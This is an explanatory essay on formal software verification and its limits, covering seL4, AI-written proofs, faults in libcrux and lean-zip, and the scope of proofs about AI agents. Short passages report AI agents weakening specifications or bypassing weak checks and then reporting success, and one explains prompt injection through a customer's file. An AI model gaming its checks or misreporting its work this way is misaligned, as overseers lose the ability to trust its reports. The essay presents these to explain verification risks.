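The verification boundary is the line between what has been proved and what must be trusted without proof. The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for the proof to hold of the running system. For a source-code proof of the lookup tool, it includes the database, the compiler, the processor and the proof checker. To conclude that strangers cannot get a customer's record, the company must also trust the login code that supplies c. An attacker who logs in as another customer would receive that customer's record, and the proof would still hold.

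Differences between a formal model and the code are easy to overlook when an AI system writes the model. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a benchmark in which researchers asked Claude to model how the database Etcd uses Raft, a published method for keeping several computers in agreement. Claude returned roughly the description in the appendix of the original Raft paper. This model passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Formal models written by leading AI systems scored nearly 100 per cent for syntax but about 46 per cent for matching the real code.

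Tolmach and Klaus recommend translating the code with a tool that follows fixed rules, because fixing a rule corrects every translation that uses it. An easier check is to run the formal model and the program on the same inputs and compare the results. This finds some translation errors but doesn't prove that the model and the program are equivalent.

### seL4, the strongest standard case

An operating system's kernel has unrestricted access to the hardware, so one fault in it can undermine every program on the machine. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) proves that the C code of a small kernel, also called seL4, always follows its specification, even when malicious programs call it.

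The kernel's proof uses a method called refinement, which shows that a detailed version of a system does only what a more abstract version allows. The team first proved that a detailed, executable design refines the abstract specification, and then that the C code refines the design, so the C code also refines the specification. If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel therefore cannot crash, enter an infinite loop or be compromised by a buffer overflow.

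Most of the work concerned invariants, which are properties that every operation must preserve. The team proved more than 150 of them. One is that any reference the kernel might follow leads to an object of the right type.

The seL4 project has since extended the proofs. On some processors, automatic tools verify the compiled machine code, so the compiler no longer has to be trusted. Further proofs show that the specification prevents programs from reading or altering each other's data without permission. Not every configuration has all these proofs, so a developer who relies on seL4 should say which configuration they use.

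seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what remains on the trusted side of the boundary:

- The hand-written assembly code, about 340 lines for ARM processors, is correct.
- The hardware works as its mathematical description predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- The code that manages the processor's caches works and doesn't affect the kernel's behaviour.
- The boot code, about 1,200 lines, loads the kernel and puts it into the right starting state.
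- The team identified every condition needed for the kernel's own use of virtual memory, the hardware's system for translating memory addresses. The proof checker doesn't confirm that this list is complete.
- Devices that can write directly to memory don't overwrite the kernel.
- For confidentiality, the description of the hardware includes every channel through which information can leak. The project knows that this is false, since an attacker may learn something from how long operations take.

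The project also assumes that its logic is consistent and that the prover checked the proof correctly, but considers errors there much less likely. It argues that listing its assumptions is an advantage, because reviewers can concentrate on a few small pieces of code instead of reading thousands of lines. Many claims of formal verification would be easier to judge if they came with such a list. The project reports no functional faults in the verified code since 2009, although people have found some in the unverified parts.

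Proofs about a kernel don't cover the programs that run on it. If the support agent ran on seL4, the kernel could prevent a hijacked component from accessing another component's memory, provided the developer set the permissions correctly, but the lookup tool could still return the wrong customer's record.

The original proof took about 20 person-years, 11 of them on work specific to seL4 and the rest on tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* reports 200,000 lines of proof for 7,500 verified lines of C. Testing and student projects had found 16 bugs in the C code before verification began in earnest, and verification found another 144. Klein and colleagues estimated that a second kernel of the same kind would need about six person-years of proof.

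### Proofs written by AI

Language models have since made proofs much cheaper to write. In ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026), the programmer Adam Langley describes writing a decompressor in Lean for Zstandard, a common compression format. One part builds a table that the decoder uses to turn bits into symbols. Langley had language models prove four properties of this table, including that it has the right size and that no step leads outside it. Several models did this in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription.

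Langley notes that the decompressor is a toy that runs ten times slower than the standard one, and that the models had to change his code to make the proof easier. He also warns that the effort might grow quickly in larger systems.

De Moura reports a larger experiment, in which Claude rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean with little human help. Claude then proved that compressing any data below a gigabyte and decompressing the result gives back the original. The theorem applies to the Lean version, not the C library in everyday use. It covers only files that the Lean compressor produced, and an attacker would probably send a malformed file. It also doesn't establish that the compressor makes data smaller.

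In *Hardening Linux's C Code* (Klaus, 2026), Runtime Verification, a company that sells verification services, describes its own work on Linux. Its engineers chose code that reads the description a video camera sends to the computer. This code had contained two serious memory errors, reported 16 years apart. The engineers rewrote it in Rust, a language that prevents many such errors, with language models helping at every step. After they fixed one mismatch, the C and Rust versions gave the same results in 54,019 test runs.

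A tool then translated the Rust code into Lean. The engineers proved that no input causes undefined behaviour, which is any operation whose result the language does not define. They also proved that the code never sets aside space for fewer items than it later writes, which was the core of the more recent error. As of August 2026 they had not finished proving that valid input never makes the program stop abruptly. The proofs cover only the Rust version, and only testing links that version to the C code in Linux.

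Two larger projects work on compiled code. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a collaboration with the company Theorem. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the proofs total 180 million lines. That averages about 1.5 million lines per library, roughly seven times the length of the original seL4 proof.

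Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that Google DeepMind verified the encryption library of the messaging app Signal. AI agents wrote 5.3 million lines of Lean about the library's machine code, and they also wrote the definitions of how the processor's instructions behave. Those definitions belong to the trusted computing base, because an error in them could mean that a valid proof doesn't apply to the real processor.

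In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model small enough to run locally that proved 51.67 per cent of 660 theorems from the seL4 project. The best earlier result was 27.06 per cent, on a different selection of theorems. Human experts had already stated the 660 theorems, so the model didn't have to decide what was worth proving.

### Why the specification becomes the hard part

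A reliable checker can check 180 million lines of proof that no one could read, but a person still has to read the specification. Tolmach and Klaus use the example of a queue shared by several parts of a program. Before proving anything, its developer must decide whether to prove memory safety or the order in which items leave the queue, and whether to allow for the computer running out of memory. A prover cannot make these choices, so a proof can be valid and still establish the wrong property.

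Experts can miss a weak specification. Lahiri describes one that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements common to two lists. It required every returned element to appear in both lists and forbade duplicates. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it.

One way to find such weaknesses is to take an input with a known correct output, change the output to a wrong one, and see whether the specification rejects it. For the file guard, the correct response to "/repo/../secrets" is to refuse. If the developer changes this to "accept", the original specification still holds, which shows that it is too weak. The method works well, but only for inputs that somebody has already thought to test.

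The problem gets worse when the same AI system writes both the specification and the proof. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which researchers gave a model the false step "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51" (the correct value is 45) to translate into Lean. The model made x a whole number without noting it. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable. *Specula* (2026), on a system for writing formal models with AI agents, warns that agents may reach their goal by weakening the properties they are supposed to check. An agent that couldn't prove the better specification of the file guard might go back to the weak one and report success.

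De Moura is more optimistic, arguing that a specification is usually easier to write than a fast program, and that a slow program that is obviously correct can serve as the specification for a fast one. Klein and colleagues similarly report that seL4's abstract specification is a third the size of its C code and uses simpler concepts. Trying to prove a statement also exposes mistakes in it. Klaus reports that an AI prover found a counterexample to a statement her team had thought obviously true.

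These arguments are convincing for software that follows published standards, such as compression libraries. They are weaker for systems whose purpose nobody has written down precisely, including most AI prototypes.

### What happens when the code changes

A proof applies to the exact version the checker examined. If the developer of the lookup tool changes one line, the checker has to run again. This takes little effort if the old proof still works. If it doesn't, somebody has to find out whether the new code is wrong or only the proof needs repair.

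When a proof is about a formal model of a program, the developer has to update the model after changing the code, before rerunning the checker. The checker never reads the code, so it will accept the old proof however much the code has changed.

Klein and colleagues recorded the cost of re-verifying seL4 after several kinds of change:

| Change to seL4 | Size of the change | Work to re-verify |
|---|---|---|
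| A new call that combines existing ones | One day to design and write | Less than a person-week |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Altered about 12 per cent of the prototype's code and added 37 per cent | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
| Single-use permissions to reply to a message | Less than 5 per cent of the code | About one person-year |

The size of an edit is therefore a poor guide to how much proof work it requires. The reply permissions needed little code, but they broke invariants that proofs throughout the kernel relied on.

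AI can also reduce this effort. Lean's developers describe a project at Microsoft to verify SymCrypt, the company's main cryptographic library, while engineers are still rewriting it for new hardware. A project member says the team is verifying code faster than it can write it.

A proof that the checker has accepted can stop applying even if the code doesn't change. Computer Things gives the example of an outside service that changes the format of its responses. The proof of the lookup tool has a similar weakness, because the company wants to protect customers but the specification mentions only account numbers. If the company reassigned closed accounts' numbers to new customers, the tool could show a new customer the previous holder's record and still meet its specification.

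## Faults found in formally verified software

Researchers have found faults in compilers, cryptographic libraries and other programs whose developers had proved them correct. These faults can lie in four places, and the support agent's lookup tool could have any of them:

| Where the fault lies | What it might be in the lookup tool |
|---|---|
| Outside the verification boundary | The login code gives the tool the wrong customer's number |
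| In the specification | The developer wrote account(r) = n instead of account(r) = c, which permits any record the agent asks for |
| In a proof that nobody checked | The build system skips the proof because it is slow, but the status page still lists it as complete |
| In the proof checker, compiler or runtime (code that supports a program while it runs) | The compiler produces instructions that compare account numbers wrongly |

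### Two early studies

CompCert is a C compiler whose developers proved that its main stages preserve the meaning of the programs they translate. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested CompCert and several ordinary compilers on randomly generated programs. They compiled each program with different compilers and ran the results. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler had made a mistake.

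In three years the team reported more than 325 new bugs to compiler developers. All the ordinary compilers had faults in their middle stages, which make programs faster. CompCert's developers had verified those stages, and the team found no faults there, although it found some in CompCert's unverified parts. By early 2011, the team had used about six years of processor time without finding a program that CompCert's development version compiled wrongly. This is unusually good evidence for formal verification because the team put all the compilers through the same kind of test.

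However, *SoK* cites two faults that other researchers found in the verified parts. One went undetected during verification because the specification was incomplete, and the other because of a false axiom (a statement that the prover accepts without proof).

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three verified systems that each run across several networked computers. They found 16 bugs by reading the code and testing it. Some bugs crashed servers or returned wrong results, and others undermined the proofs. Most arose where verified code met unverified code. The researchers then built a testing tool focused on those places that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

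### Faults outside libcrux's proofs

In 2026 a public dispute about the cryptographic library libcrux raised the same issues. Cryspen, a formal verification company, developed libcrux in the language Rust. The library includes ML-KEM, a method for two computers to agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, a method for signing data. Both are US standards meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers. Cryspen proved properties of parts of the library in the proof language F*.

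Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) traces the dispute to November 2025, when the programmer Filippo Valsorda reported that libcrux could generate different keys and signatures from the same starting data on different computers. Some processors lack an instruction that speeds up SHA-3, a function that ML-DSA relies on. On those processors libcrux used unverified substitute code, which passed the wrong arguments and corrupted the result. Cryspen fixed the fault but, according to Symbolic Software, never announced it, and an outside programmer filed the only security advisory.

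Nadim Kobeissi of Symbolic Software, which audits cryptographic software, then searched libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, counts thirteen vulnerabilities in the two libraries, eleven of them new. Nine were in unverified code, including these:

| Fault | Consequence |
|---|---|
| A message counter in hpke-rs returned to zero after about 4.3 billion messages | The library reused numbers that must never repeat, which can let an attacker read messages |
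| hpke-rs didn't reject a shared secret consisting only of zeros | An attacker could supply a malicious public key and make the session's keys predictable |
| A wrapper around a decryption function in libcrux mishandled errors | One malformed message could crash the program |
| Two versions of the code, for different processors, ordered bytes differently | Signal's users had real decryption failures |
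| libcrux altered its random data too early when it generated one type of key | Keys lost 5 of 256 bits of randomness, which still left far too many for anyone to guess |

The decryption fault was at the boundary between verified and unverified code. The verified function correctly returned an error when it received a malformed message, but the unverified wrapper crashed instead of passing the error on. The correct line was directly below the faulty one, but somebody had commented it out.

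Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen's libcrux* (2026) describes a security check that could never reject a signature. An ML-DSA signature contains a list of numbers, and the standard requires the verifier to reject the signature if any of them is too large. In the smallest version of ML-DSA, every number must have an absolute value below 130,994. The code used a limit of 262,066 because a programmer had doubled one constant. The signature's format cannot represent a number larger than 131,072, so no signature could reach that limit.

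The signing code in libcrux used the correct limit, and an honest signer never produces numbers above it. A malicious signer, however, could produce a signature that libcrux accepts and other libraries reject, which would matter if many computers had to agree on whether a signature was valid.

### Errors in the specifications

Kobeissi places the other four faults in libcrux's specifications and proofs. The easiest to check is a wrong constant in the specification of ML-KEM.

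ML-KEM saves space by compressing numbers between 0 and 3,328 to d bits each. To decompress a value x, it multiplies x by 3,329, divides by 2^d and rounds to the nearest whole number. A program can do this rounding by adding half the divisor before it divides, and then dropping the fraction. Half of 2^d is 2^(d−1), so for d = 4 the program should add 8. With x = 1, the standard gives:

(1 × 3329 + 8) / 16 = 208.56, which becomes 208

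According to Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code*, the specification added 1,664 whatever the value of d:

(1 × 3329 + 1664) / 16 = 312.06, which becomes 312

The number 1,664 is correct for compression, which divides by 3,329, but the author had evidently copied it into the formula for decompression. The specification had been wrong since its first version in August 2024. The incorrect and correct decompression formulas disagree on many inputs. Symbolic Software exaggerates a little when it claims that they disagree on every input, since both give 0 for d = 11 and x = 0.

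The Rust code that users ran had the correct formula, but the specification had a wrong constant. Because the two gave different answers, an attempt to prove fully that they matched should have failed, and the failure would have led someone to the constant. This contradicts Symbolic Software's argument that even completed proofs would only have shown the code to be correct against the wrong definition.

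The same specification omitted a step from encryption. ML-KEM converts polynomials into a form that is faster to multiply, and must convert the product back before adding anything to it. The specification added the unconverted product to ordinary polynomials, so its result was meaningless. The Rust code was again correct. A comment beside it described the calculation correctly in English, but the formal statement attached to the function repeated the specification's mistake.

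The specification error in ML-DSA concerned instructions that let Intel and AMD processors multiply many numbers at once. The F* definition of multiplication took two inputs, x and y, but returned x × x. The prover did not detect the error because the developers had hidden this definition from its automatic solver, which instead used several axioms that described ordinary multiplication.

Symbolic Software concludes that proofs built on these axioms would accept the code whether or not it was correct. This seems too strong, because a contradiction between the axioms and the definition can be used to prove anything only if the solver has access to both, and it had no access to the definition. The axioms also roughly described what the processor does. However, nobody had proved the axioms, so the proofs required more trust than a reader would expect.

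### Proofs that never ran

The fourth specification or proof fault Kobeissi reported was a false statement about a function that unpacks 12-bit numbers, which range from 0 to 4,095. The statement limited them to 0 or 1 because its author had copied it from a similar function for 1-bit numbers and forgotten to change the limit.

A proof checker should have rejected this immediately. Symbolic Software found three reasons why that didn't happen:

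1. F* can "admit" a file, which means accepting its statements without checking them. The build system listed this file as slow to check and admitted slow files by default.
2. The proof of the false statement called a helper program. When F* ran in its less strict "lax" mode, the helper accepted every goal it received.
3. A developer could turn on full checking with a setting, but none of the project's scripts or automated tests did so.

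The project's status page nevertheless had "yes" in all three columns for this file, including correctness, while a comment at the top of the file gave its status as "Lax". The status page was wrong, and it was the record users were most likely to see.

The same practice explains how the wrong rounding constant went undetected. The file that should have connected ML-KEM's code to its specification was on the list of admitted files, yet the status page also had three "yes" entries for it. For ML-DSA, the developers listed 27 files as verified, mostly for arithmetic and encoding, but admitted the files containing the main procedures for generating keys, signing and checking signatures. Both faults in the signature checker were in admitted files.

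AI agents could make unchecked proofs more common. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes agents that wrote security software in Ada/SPARK, a language with a built-in prover. The prover proved 49,280 individual statements, called proof obligations. But when the checks were weak, the agents tried to bypass them and reported success. The prover also missed some defects, which the project resolved by comparing outputs with known correct answers, connecting the software to other programs, and having people review the specifications.

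### Cryspen's reply

Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, answered the criticism on 12 February 2026 in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026). Bhargavan accepts that verified libraries can have bugs and admits to having written the faulty substitute code for SHA-3. The fault did not appear in testing because the newer ARM machines Bhargavan used never ran the substitute code.

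The reply defends Cryspen with three main points. The company documents which parts of each package it has verified. All the packages have version numbers below 0.1, which marks them as unfinished, and users should ask the developers whether a package is ready for their purpose. Experience with an older library, HACL*, shows that verified code stays largely free of bugs even when the code around it has bugs.

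HACL* is the strongest of these examples. Its developers wrote 245,000 lines of verified F* code and generated 135,000 lines of C and assembly from it, which Firefox and Linux both use. In nine years the project found two errors in its specifications and had to change the code and proofs. Users more often found bugs in the unverified C, for example in how it ordered bytes on unusual processors, even though it was only about 1,800 lines long, a little over 1 per cent of the size of the generated code.

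The point about unfinished software is weaker. *libcrux 0.0.4*, Cryspen's documentation for the library, warns that it is a pre-release. But the page's subtitle is "The Formally Verified Cryptography Library", and the fault that affected Signal shows that people were already relying on the code. Cryspen was more careful on its product page, claiming only that verification eliminates certain bugs from "large sections" of the code.

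The claim about documentation is the most seriously flawed, because the documentation was wrong about some of the files. Bhargavan also wrote that the project must reverify all its code before accepting any change. That is hard to reconcile with a build system that skipped slow proofs by default and, according to Symbolic Software, never ran them automatically.

Bhargavan added that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. Symbolic Software published the specification errors and the false statement after this reply. Whether they contradict it depends on what "verified code" means. All four were faults in what Cryspen presented as verification, but none affected the program that users ran.

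### Repairs, interests and a new company

The two sides also quarrelled about how Cryspen had treated Kobeissi. Symbolic Software says that Cryspen blocked its account, rejected its proposed fixes and later adopted them under the name of Cryspen's chief executive, Franziskus Kiefer. Bhargavan asked reviewers to work constructively with the developers and be patient while they investigate. The developers did credit Kobeissi for several reports. Cryspen's security advisory *GHSA-435g-fcv3-8j26* (2026) names him as the first to report the decryption crash and the key-generation fault, and Wiz's *GHSA-g433-pq76-6cmf* reproduces a similar credit for the missing check in hpke-rs. On 4 March the developers also repaired both faults in the ML-DSA signature checker and credited the person who found them.

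Symbolic Software sells audits, so it had a commercial interest. In May, Symbolic Software (2026) also presented its own competitor to hpke-rs and compared the two libraries' speed. Readers can still check most of its findings, because it gives the relevant lines of code and the arithmetic. Its commercial interest is a better reason to doubt its more general accusations than these findings, such as the claim that Cryspen deliberately buried the first fault.

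The latest version of Kobeissi's paper, dated 25 June 2026, attributes the libraries to "CE Labs". Cryspen's *Announcing CE Labs* (2026), published the same day, describes CE Labs as a spin-off from Cryspen, led by Kiefer, that will work on cryptographic engineering. Cryspen continues under Bhargavan and will concentrate on verification tools. Bhargavan's February reply was therefore a statement by Cryspen, made before CE Labs existed. The vulnerability record in Lutra Security's *libcrux before 0.0.6 Cryptographic Implementation Bug Fixes* (2026), from August, lists the vendor as "celabshq".

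### Amazon's library

Kobeissi also compared libcrux with the verified parts of Amazon's cryptographic library, AWS-LC, and found the same types of gap in both, but the developers managed them differently. According to *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt*, Red Sky Alliance's summary of the paper, Amazon states that its proofs cover only parts of the library, checks the proofs automatically after every change, and keeps a machine-readable record of what it has verified on which processors.

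Only some of Amazon's proofs are deeper than Cryspen's. Kostic (2026) explains that Amazon's ML-KEM consists of C code and hand-written assembly, which the developers verify with different tools. They prove that the assembly computes the right result. They prove that the C code uses memory and data types safely, but only in some cases that it computes the right result.

Slides by Amazon Web Services (2026) list 191 proofs for the C code of ML-KEM and 36 for its assembly, and 193 and 27 for ML-DSA. These counts make the type of guarantee clear, but they don't measure how much of the library the proofs cover, because one proof may concern a much larger function than another. A user who knows that a C function has only a memory-safety proof knows to test its results, since a wrong rounding constant would not violate memory safety.

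### A large test of lean-zip

Faults in the trusted computing base are harder for a program's developers to prevent, because other people usually wrote that software. In April 2026, a test of lean-zip, the AI-written version of the compression library zlib that de Moura had described, revealed one such fault.

In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes describes removing the theorems and documentation from lean-zip and giving the rest to Claude to attack. Without the theorems, Claude wouldn't know that the code had proofs and so wouldn't give up early. Claude ran 16 fuzzers, which feed many altered inputs to software and check for crashes, and wrote 48 malicious files based on known types of flaw in zlib.

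The fuzzers ran the software more than 105 million times in about 19 hours. They found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but they found two other faults.

One fault was in lean-zip's code for opening ZIP archives, about which its developers had proved nothing. An archive records the size of each compressed file it contains, and lean-zip tried to reserve that much memory without checking the figure against the archive's own size. A 156-byte archive with a recorded size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. The ordinary `unzip` program checks the figure and handles such a file safely.

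The other fault was in Lean's runtime, which reserves memory for every Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24. Computers store such sizes in 64 bits, so a total of 2^64 or more wraps round and starts again from zero. With n = 2^64 − 1, the runtime computes:

2^64 − 1 + 24 = 2^64 + 23, which becomes 23

The runtime would therefore reserve 23 bytes and let the program read far more data into that space. This is a buffer overflow, which attackers can sometimes use to take over a program. It affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time, and so potentially every program written in Lean 4, including formally verified ones.

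The main theorem, decompress(compress(data, level)) = data, covers only files that lean-zip's own compressor produced. A decompressor that returned nonsense for an attacker's files would still satisfy it, so the theorem doesn't explain the lack of memory errors. Claude, which still didn't know about the proofs, credited Lean's type system, which prevents many unsafe operations in every Lean program. The fuzzing adds evidence about hostile input, because the fuzzers altered files in ways no compressor would. Without a similar test of an ordinary library, it is hard to know how much the proofs contributed.

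The test also shows how easily people overestimate what a proof covers. At the start of the article, kirancodes describes the code left after the removals as "purely the verified code", but later explains that the archive reader had no theorems even in the original code.

### Faults in proof tools

Verified programs can misbehave because of errors in the runtime, and an error in a proof tool can make a false statement look proved. In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits reported such an error in the proof tool Lean. The company's *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* presents a few lines of Lean code that seemed to prove the theorem, whose real proof took more than 350 years to find.

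The fault was in `String.Pos.Raw.extract`, a function that copies part of a string. Lean has a logical definition of this function for use in proofs and a faster compiled version for running programs. Given a request for one byte at an extremely large position, the logical definition returned an empty string, but the compiled version returned the entire original string.

Lean's `native_decide` command lets users run compiled code and accept the answer as part of a proof. Trail of Bits used the logical definition to prove that the copied text was empty, and the compiled version to prove that it wasn't. Any statement can be proved from that contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

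Lean's kernel, the small core that checks each logical step, was not at fault. The `native_decide` command adds an axiom by which the user agrees to trust the compiled code, and the kernel correctly applied the logical rules to that axiom. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, and this one appeared in the list. Proofs that don't depend on `native_decide` or a similar shortcut were not affected.

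Trail of Bits found the fault with help from an AI model, GPT-5.6, while trying out a new code review method. The fault existed in all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1. Lean's developers fixed its memory-safety problem about three hours after the report and the disagreement between the two versions within five days.

Translators between programming languages and proof languages can also be wrong. Cryspen's tool hax translates Rust into F* so that developers can prove properties of the translated program. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* examines this step with five small programs written for the purpose. One implements part of the encryption method ChaCha20, which repeatedly rotates groups of bits by 16, 12, 8 and 7 places. Hax's library specified only that a rotation produces a number, not which number. The F* proof would therefore also have succeeded with rotations of 15,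 11, 7 and 6 places, which would make the encryption weak.

Another of the programs contained a loop that repeats until it finds a safe signature. Unless the programmer added a particular annotation, hax translated such loops into a form that F* could prove nothing useful about. Symbolic Software reported this to hax's maintainers and says that changing the default takes one line of code.

These programs demonstrate what hax could miss and don't reveal faults in software that people use. Ordinary tests with known answers would also have caught the wrong rotations. Symbolic Software agrees that hax works correctly for simple calculations and loops with a fixed number of steps, and confirmed by experiment that F* rejects such code when it doesn't meet its specification.

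Hardware can also undermine a proof. *SoK* points out that researchers discovered Spectre, a processor flaw that lets one program infer another's data, five years after others proved that seL4 controls the flow of information between programs. *SoK* describes Spectre as violating the proved property, but Spectre attacks usually exploit the timing of operations, which seL4's proof leaves out. The theorem therefore remained true but protected users less than they might have expected.

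### How much the proofs achieved

In libcrux and hpke-rs, all the faults that changed the software's behavior were in unverified code. This agrees with the history of CompCert and HACL* and seems to be strong evidence for formal verification, though the libcrux part is weaker because the build system skipped some of the proofs. The code those proofs should have covered was correct because of careful programming and testing.

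Other tests of libcrux have the same limitation. They suggest that the code was good, but they don't show that verification was the reason. In March 2026, Symbolic Software (2026) reported testing 15 widely used implementations of the new standards, including libcrux and libraries without comparable proofs, and finding no security vulnerabilities in any of them. A cross-check by the programmer bshastry made about 181 million calls to several implementations of ML-KEM, including libcrux, and found no differences between them.

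The CompCert study remains the best evidence because it directly compared verified and unverified compilers. It supports the conclusion that a completed proof removes most of the faults it addresses. Developers can then spend their testing time on the remaining code, as Fonseca and colleagues did with their testing tool.

The problems in libcrux and lean-zip arose mainly because people took "verified" to describe a whole library. Cryspen encouraged this with its subtitle, though its detailed documentation was more cautious. A company choosing a library for its support agent would probably read the subtitle but not the build settings.

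Kobeissi proposes an audit that needs only a text editor and ordinary command-line tools. In Red Sky Alliance's summary, the auditor identifies the files the proofs don't cover, compares the specification with the published standard, confirms that the checker runs, and compares the developer's public statements with the build settings. Comparing the specification with the standard would have exposed the wrong rounding constant, and confirming that the checker runs would have exposed the false statement about 12-bit numbers.

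A developer can also test the third step by breaking the code on purpose. If the support agent's developer put the six-digit bug into the lookup tool and rebuilt it, the proof should fail. If the build still succeeded, either the checker had skipped the proof or the specification was too weak to exclude the bug.

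## What can be proved about an AI system

The support agent's lookup tool is fairly easy to verify because it is an ordinary program with a short specification. The same is true of much of the other software around a language model. The model itself is harder to verify, partly because of its size but mainly because nobody has written down exactly what a secure model would do.

### Layer by layer

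For each layer of the support agent, a developer could try to prove something useful:

| Layer | A property that somebody could prove | What the proof would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The output stays the same within a small region around one input | Whether that output was right, and what happens elsewhere |
| Calling code | Two customers never share a session | Whether the login code identified the customers correctly |
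| Tools | The permission check refuses every request that no rule allows | Whether the rules are sensible |
| Host | One program cannot read another's memory | Leaks through timing, and faults in the hardware |
| Data | Text from a ticket never decides who receives a reply | What the reply contains |

Proving that the model will not follow a hostile instruction would require a definition of "hostile" precise enough for a proof checker to apply to any text, and no such definition is generally accepted. "Please send the invoice to my accountant" is a normal request from a customer but an attack if a stranger has slipped it into that customer's file. The definition would therefore have to account for who wrote the words and what the customer wanted.

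Proofs about the data layer avoid this problem because they concern where text came from rather than what it means. A developer can specify that nothing in a ticket may change a reply's recipient, then prove that the code around the model enforces this rule whatever the model does.

### What neural-network verifiers prove

Researchers have also proved properties of neural networks, the kind of program that language models are built on. The most common property is local robustness. For a network f, an input x and a small number ε, it requires that:

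for every x', if each number in x' is within ε of the corresponding number in x, then f(x') = f(x)

Here x might be a photograph, stored as a list of brightness values, and f(x) the label that the network gives it.

Suppose a tiny network takes two numbers, computes h = max(0, x₁ − x₂), and answers "yes" if h is above 0.2. For the input (1, 0.5), h is 0.5 and the answer is "yes". If each number can change by up to 0.1, h stays between 0.3 and 0.7. A verifier that computes these bounds proves that the answer is always "yes" in this range, without testing individual inputs. If each number can change by up to 0.2, h can fall to 0.1 and the answer can change.

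Real networks chain many such steps, and the calculated ranges soon become too wide to be useful. Verifiers then split each step into two cases, one where the maximum is zero and one where it is positive. 300 steps give up to 2^300 combinations, although a good verifier can rule out most of them in large groups.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved properties of neural networks, each with 300 ReLU units, that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Useful specifications are possible because these networks have only five inputs, all physical quantities such as the distance to the other aircraft. One property proved was that the network advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left.

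By 2022, the annual neural network verification competition, VNN-COMP, included an image classifier with 138 million parameters (the numbers that a network learns in training). The properties to prove covered changes to the image ranging from altering a single pixel to slightly altering the whole image. Single-pixel changes are generally much easier to analyse, so a network's size is a poor measure of how much anybody has proved about it.

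Leading language models are far larger than this classifier, and even a verifier that could handle them would not settle whether the support agent is secure. Suppose it proved that the agent's action stays the same when somebody replaces any or all of the words in a 200-word ticket, each with one of four synonyms. The proof would cover 5^200 tickets, but not a ticket with an added sentence asking for somebody else's record. Local robustness also doesn't establish that the agent's action is correct. If the original ticket contained a successful injection, the proof would show that the agent follows it in all 5^200 wordings.

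### Cedar and OpenClaw

Proofs about the code around an AI model often apply to a separate formal model of that code. Developers differ widely in how closely they link the formal model to the code, as Amazon's Cedar and the personal assistant OpenClaw show.

Cedar is a language for writing permission rules. A program can use it to check whether, for example, a customer may read a record under the owner's rules. *Cedar* (2024) presents a formal model of the language in Lean and proves several properties of it, including that Cedar refuses a request unless at least one rule permits it, and that a rule forbidding a request overrides any rule permitting it. Customers use a separate program written in Rust.

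The developers check that the two agree by running about 100 million random tests a night on both and comparing the answers. They release a version only if the formal model, the proofs and these tests are all up to date. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), both the proofs and the random tests exposed subtle bugs before release.

Even this many tests could miss a request that the test generator rarely or never produces. The developers reduce this risk by designing their generators to reach as much of the code as possible.

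If the support agent used Cedar, its developer could accurately say that Amazon has proved properties of Cedar's formal model and tests the real program against that model every night. This would not mean that the agent is verified, or even that its permission rules are right, because Cedar works correctly even when it enforces a rule that lets every customer read every record.

The link between formal models and code is much weaker in OpenClaw. Its *Formal verification (security models)* describes models written in TLA+, a language for specifying how a system moves from one state to another. The models cover some of the assistant's riskiest functions, including approving commands and separating sessions. A model checker searches each model up to a bound.

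Many of these models come with a deliberately faulty version to test whether the checker can find a violation. In one faulty version, two connection requests arrive together when there is room for only one. Both pass the capacity check and connect, exceeding the limit.

OpenClaw's developers state that their formal models don't prove the assistant secure in all respects, and that the code may no longer match the models. No automatic check compares the two. The developers can therefore say that they modelled certain functions and found no violations within the bounds they checked, but not that the current code has the same properties. Outsiders cannot repeat the results because the repository that held the models is not publicly reachable.

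By default, OpenClaw puts all direct messages into one continuing session, which suits an assistant with a single owner. Operators with several users have to choose a setting that isolates the users from one another. A help desk that overlooked this setting could mix up its customers' conversations without contradicting the formal models.

### An abstract and its model check

*Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (Sharma, 2026) proposes a system that prevents agents from producing forbidden actions. The system turns an organisation's policy into a grammar. Before the language model chooses each piece of text, the system sets the probability of every choice that would break the grammar to zero. Sharma's example is an agent that recommends doses of a cancer drug for children.

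The abstract reports that forbidden actions were unreachable in a bounded model with 324 distinct states. This matches what the model checker did, but readers may not realise how little 324 states can represent. The model contains one agent and three possible actions: a safe dose, an unsafe dose and a case that needs a person's decision. Sharma acknowledges that it does not cover several agents acting at once, realistic conflicts between policy updates, or unlimited sequences of updates.

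The model also assumes that the policy correctly separates valid actions from invalid ones. A dose within the permitted range would pass even if it were dangerous when combined with another drug. Sharma also acknowledges this limitation.

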